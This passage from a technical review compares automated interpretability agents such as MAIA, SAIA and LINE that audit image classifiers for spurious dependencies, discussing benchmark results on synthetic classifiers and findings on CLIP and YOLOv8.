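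The design also removes much of the doubt about whether the new classifier uses the selected neurons, because it has no others. A neuron that responds mostly to the breed and a little to the background can still let the classifier use some of the shortcut, which may be why choosing neurons with balanced data worked better.

The margins between the methods are less certain than they look in the table. Results for random sets of 22 neurons varied by about 5 points, and MAIA and MILAN, with only one result each, are also about 5 points apart. MAIA's lead over random selection is much larger, at 13 points. The task also suits MAIA, because dogs and landscapes are easy to name and easy for a text-to-image model to draw.

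### Testing the class output directly

An auditor who wants to know what a decision depends on can treat a class output as the neuron instead of examining hidden neurons. The label is then known in advance, so the auditor looks at which images of the class score high or low. A hidden neuron may detect a feature that the classifier doesn't use, but the class output directly determines the decision. This method doesn't locate the cause inside the network, so it doesn't show an engineer which part to remove.

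Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA in this way on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. They gave the agent a class name and told it to look for settings in which the classifier assigned pictures of the class a relatively low probability, or for a subset of the class that the classifier favored. For some classes, such as "flagpole", MAIA found that the classifier behaved uniformly. The researchers describe the experiment as exploratory and say it reveals only broad kinds of failure. They do not measure how often the biases MAIA reports are real.

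SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* by Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, adds a test of its own conclusions. It works in rounds:

1. **Hypotheses and experiments.** Given a model and a concept, such as "teddy bear", SAIA lists attributes that might raise or lower the model's score, and generates and edits images to test them. Its instructions suggest kinds of bias to consider, including settings, demographic groups, lighting and camera angle.
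2. **Conclusion.** It writes one description, for example that the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings.
3. **Self-evaluation.** A separate language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the description is right and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 must contain a teddy bear. A text-to-image model draws them, and the model under study scores them.
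4. **Reflection.** If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the 20 pictures with their scores, along with ten real images that scored highest, and starts a new round of experiments.

In the teddy bear example, the high scores were associated with children playing with the bear, not with classrooms in general, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most runs stop after two to four rounds, and the limit is ten. Ten rounds cost about $3 in total, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

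### 130 models with known biases

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial classifiers, each with one dependency they chose. Each classifier combines two existing models. In a bird detector that depends on beaches, for example, Grounding DINO detects the bird and SigLIP checks for a beach. A bird on a beach gets its full score, a bird elsewhere gets a reduced score, and a picture without a bird gets a low random score. The size of the reduction sets the strength of the dependency.

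The dependencies fall into 18 categories. Some concern properties of the object, such as its color or material, and others concern its setting or state, such as a vase with flowers in it. Others concern the apparent age or gender of a person in the picture, as estimated by the FairFace model. Another group reverses common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men.

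SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores on new generated pictures more accurately with each round of reflection. They were also more accurate than descriptions from three alternatives: a MILAN-style single pass over the strongest images, a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and language model, and the best of ten such agents. The improvement held for both strong and weak dependencies, though weak ones were harder to find.

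Some of this gain is built into the procedure, because the score that ranks the methods is almost the same as the one SAIA uses to decide whether to continue, so more rounds should raise it. The comparison with ten agents partly addresses this concern, since the researchers picked the best of the ten by that same score and SAIA still scored higher. SAIA's advantage was more modest in a second test, in which GPT-4 read the true dependency and two descriptions and chose the description closer in meaning. With strong dependencies, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description about 60% of the time against each alternative, where 50% would mean no preference.

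Ten other classifiers each depended on two conditions. Five required both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five required at least one.

| Classifier requires | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both attributes | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | MAIA | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| either attribute | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| | MAIA | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

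Each row covers only five classifiers, but the contrast makes sense. If a classifier needs both wood and a beach, wooden benches in a park score low, so self-evaluation reveals that the description "wooden benches" is incomplete. If either is enough, the same description passes, because wooden benches score high and most other benches score low. Li and colleagues think the agent tends to stop once it has found one attribute. For the bench detector that accepted either, SAIA settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Finding one bias in an audit is therefore not evidence that it is the only one.

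SAIA also did worse on the reversed associations, which Li and colleagues attribute to biases in the underlying language model. The image generator was biased too. When prompted for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man, so SAIA needed extra rounds to discover that a tie detector relied on the presence of men. SAIA handled outright generator failures well. When the researchers replaced half of its prompts with empty ones, it detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and either changed its approach or ignored the pictures.

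### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used models, a CLIP model and the object detector YOLOv8. For CLIP, they measured how similar each image was to a text such as "a picture of a scientist". SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognize scientists. It also concluded that YOLOv8, used here for autonomous driving, detects pedestrians better at crosswalks, and bikers better from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

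Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on real photographs that had or lacked the attribute, because generated pictures alone would be weak evidence for claims about a deployed model. The table shows the average scores.

| Model and concept | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
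| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences go in the same direction on real photographs, but their sizes change a lot. The differences for CLIP shrink, almost to zero for wine glasses. Those for YOLOv8 grow, and the model barely responds to pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would matter for road safety if the result holds up.

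The real photographs are a less controlled test than the generated ones, though. A pedestrian on a crosswalk is often close to the camera and in full view, while one elsewhere may be distant or half hidden behind a parked car. Distance or occlusion could explain a score of 0.07 even if the crosswalk had no effect. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs without changing the people would test whether it affects the score.

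Whether a dependency is spurious is also a matter of judgement. Little in a photograph besides a classroom marks someone as a teacher, so CLIP's reliance on classrooms may be reasonable for captioning but harmful for sorting people by occupation. Li and colleagues leave this decision to the model's users.

### Naming features that are already under suspicion

LINE and DEXTER instead start from a feature linked to a class and generate pictures that show what activates it. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared their system, LINE, with DEXTER and DiffExplainer using the Salient ImageNet protocol, which distinguishes a class's core features from its bias features. The classifier was a robust ResNet-50, meaning one trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input.

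Zaigrajew and colleagues took the five bias features most strongly linked to the class "bathing cap". LINE generally activated the features better than *DEXTER* did, but it failed on one labeled "graduation attire". They attribute the failure to the feature being hard to describe and to LINE's starting list of ImageNet class names having no match for it. That explanation is odd, because "mortarboard" and "academic gown" are both ImageNet classes and LINE ranks all 1,000 at the start. The feature may respond to something narrower than graduation clothes, or the label may be wrong.

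This comparison provides little evidence about whether the methods can discover unknown biases, since the protocol had already identified the features as biased before LINE or *DEXTER* named them. It also measures how strongly the pictures activate a feature, not whether the feature causes the classifier to make mistakes. Similarly, LINE's test with edited photographs found that removing a volcano lowered the activation of a "volcano" neuron, but did not measure the effect on the predicted scene.

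A feature's label can affect whether an auditor investigates it. Suppose that one system labels a feature linked to the class "daisy" as "beetle", and another labels the same feature "flower". An auditor who saw the first label might suspect that the classifier uses insects to recognize daisies, while one who saw the second would see nothing wrong. To find out whether the classifier relies on insects, either auditor would need to test it on photographs of daisies with and without them.

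### Audits outside everyday photographs

Most of these experiments use dogs, street scenes and household objects, which captioners and image generators handle well, but medical images are harder. An audit should find shortcuts such as the hospital markings on chest X-rays, but a general concept list may not include them, and an agent cannot test a guess about them unless it can generate realistic X-rays.

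The last steps of the audit can use real scans instead of generated ones. A researcher could cover the marking on each scan, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the predicted probability of pneumonia changes. Testing the classifier on scans from a hospital that uses no markings, or also puts them on healthy patients, would then show how much of its accuracy depended on the markings. Neither test needs a neuron label, but someone has to suspect the markings first. A label such as "letters in the corner of the scan" could prompt that suspicion, but an incorrect label such as "lung opacity" would not.
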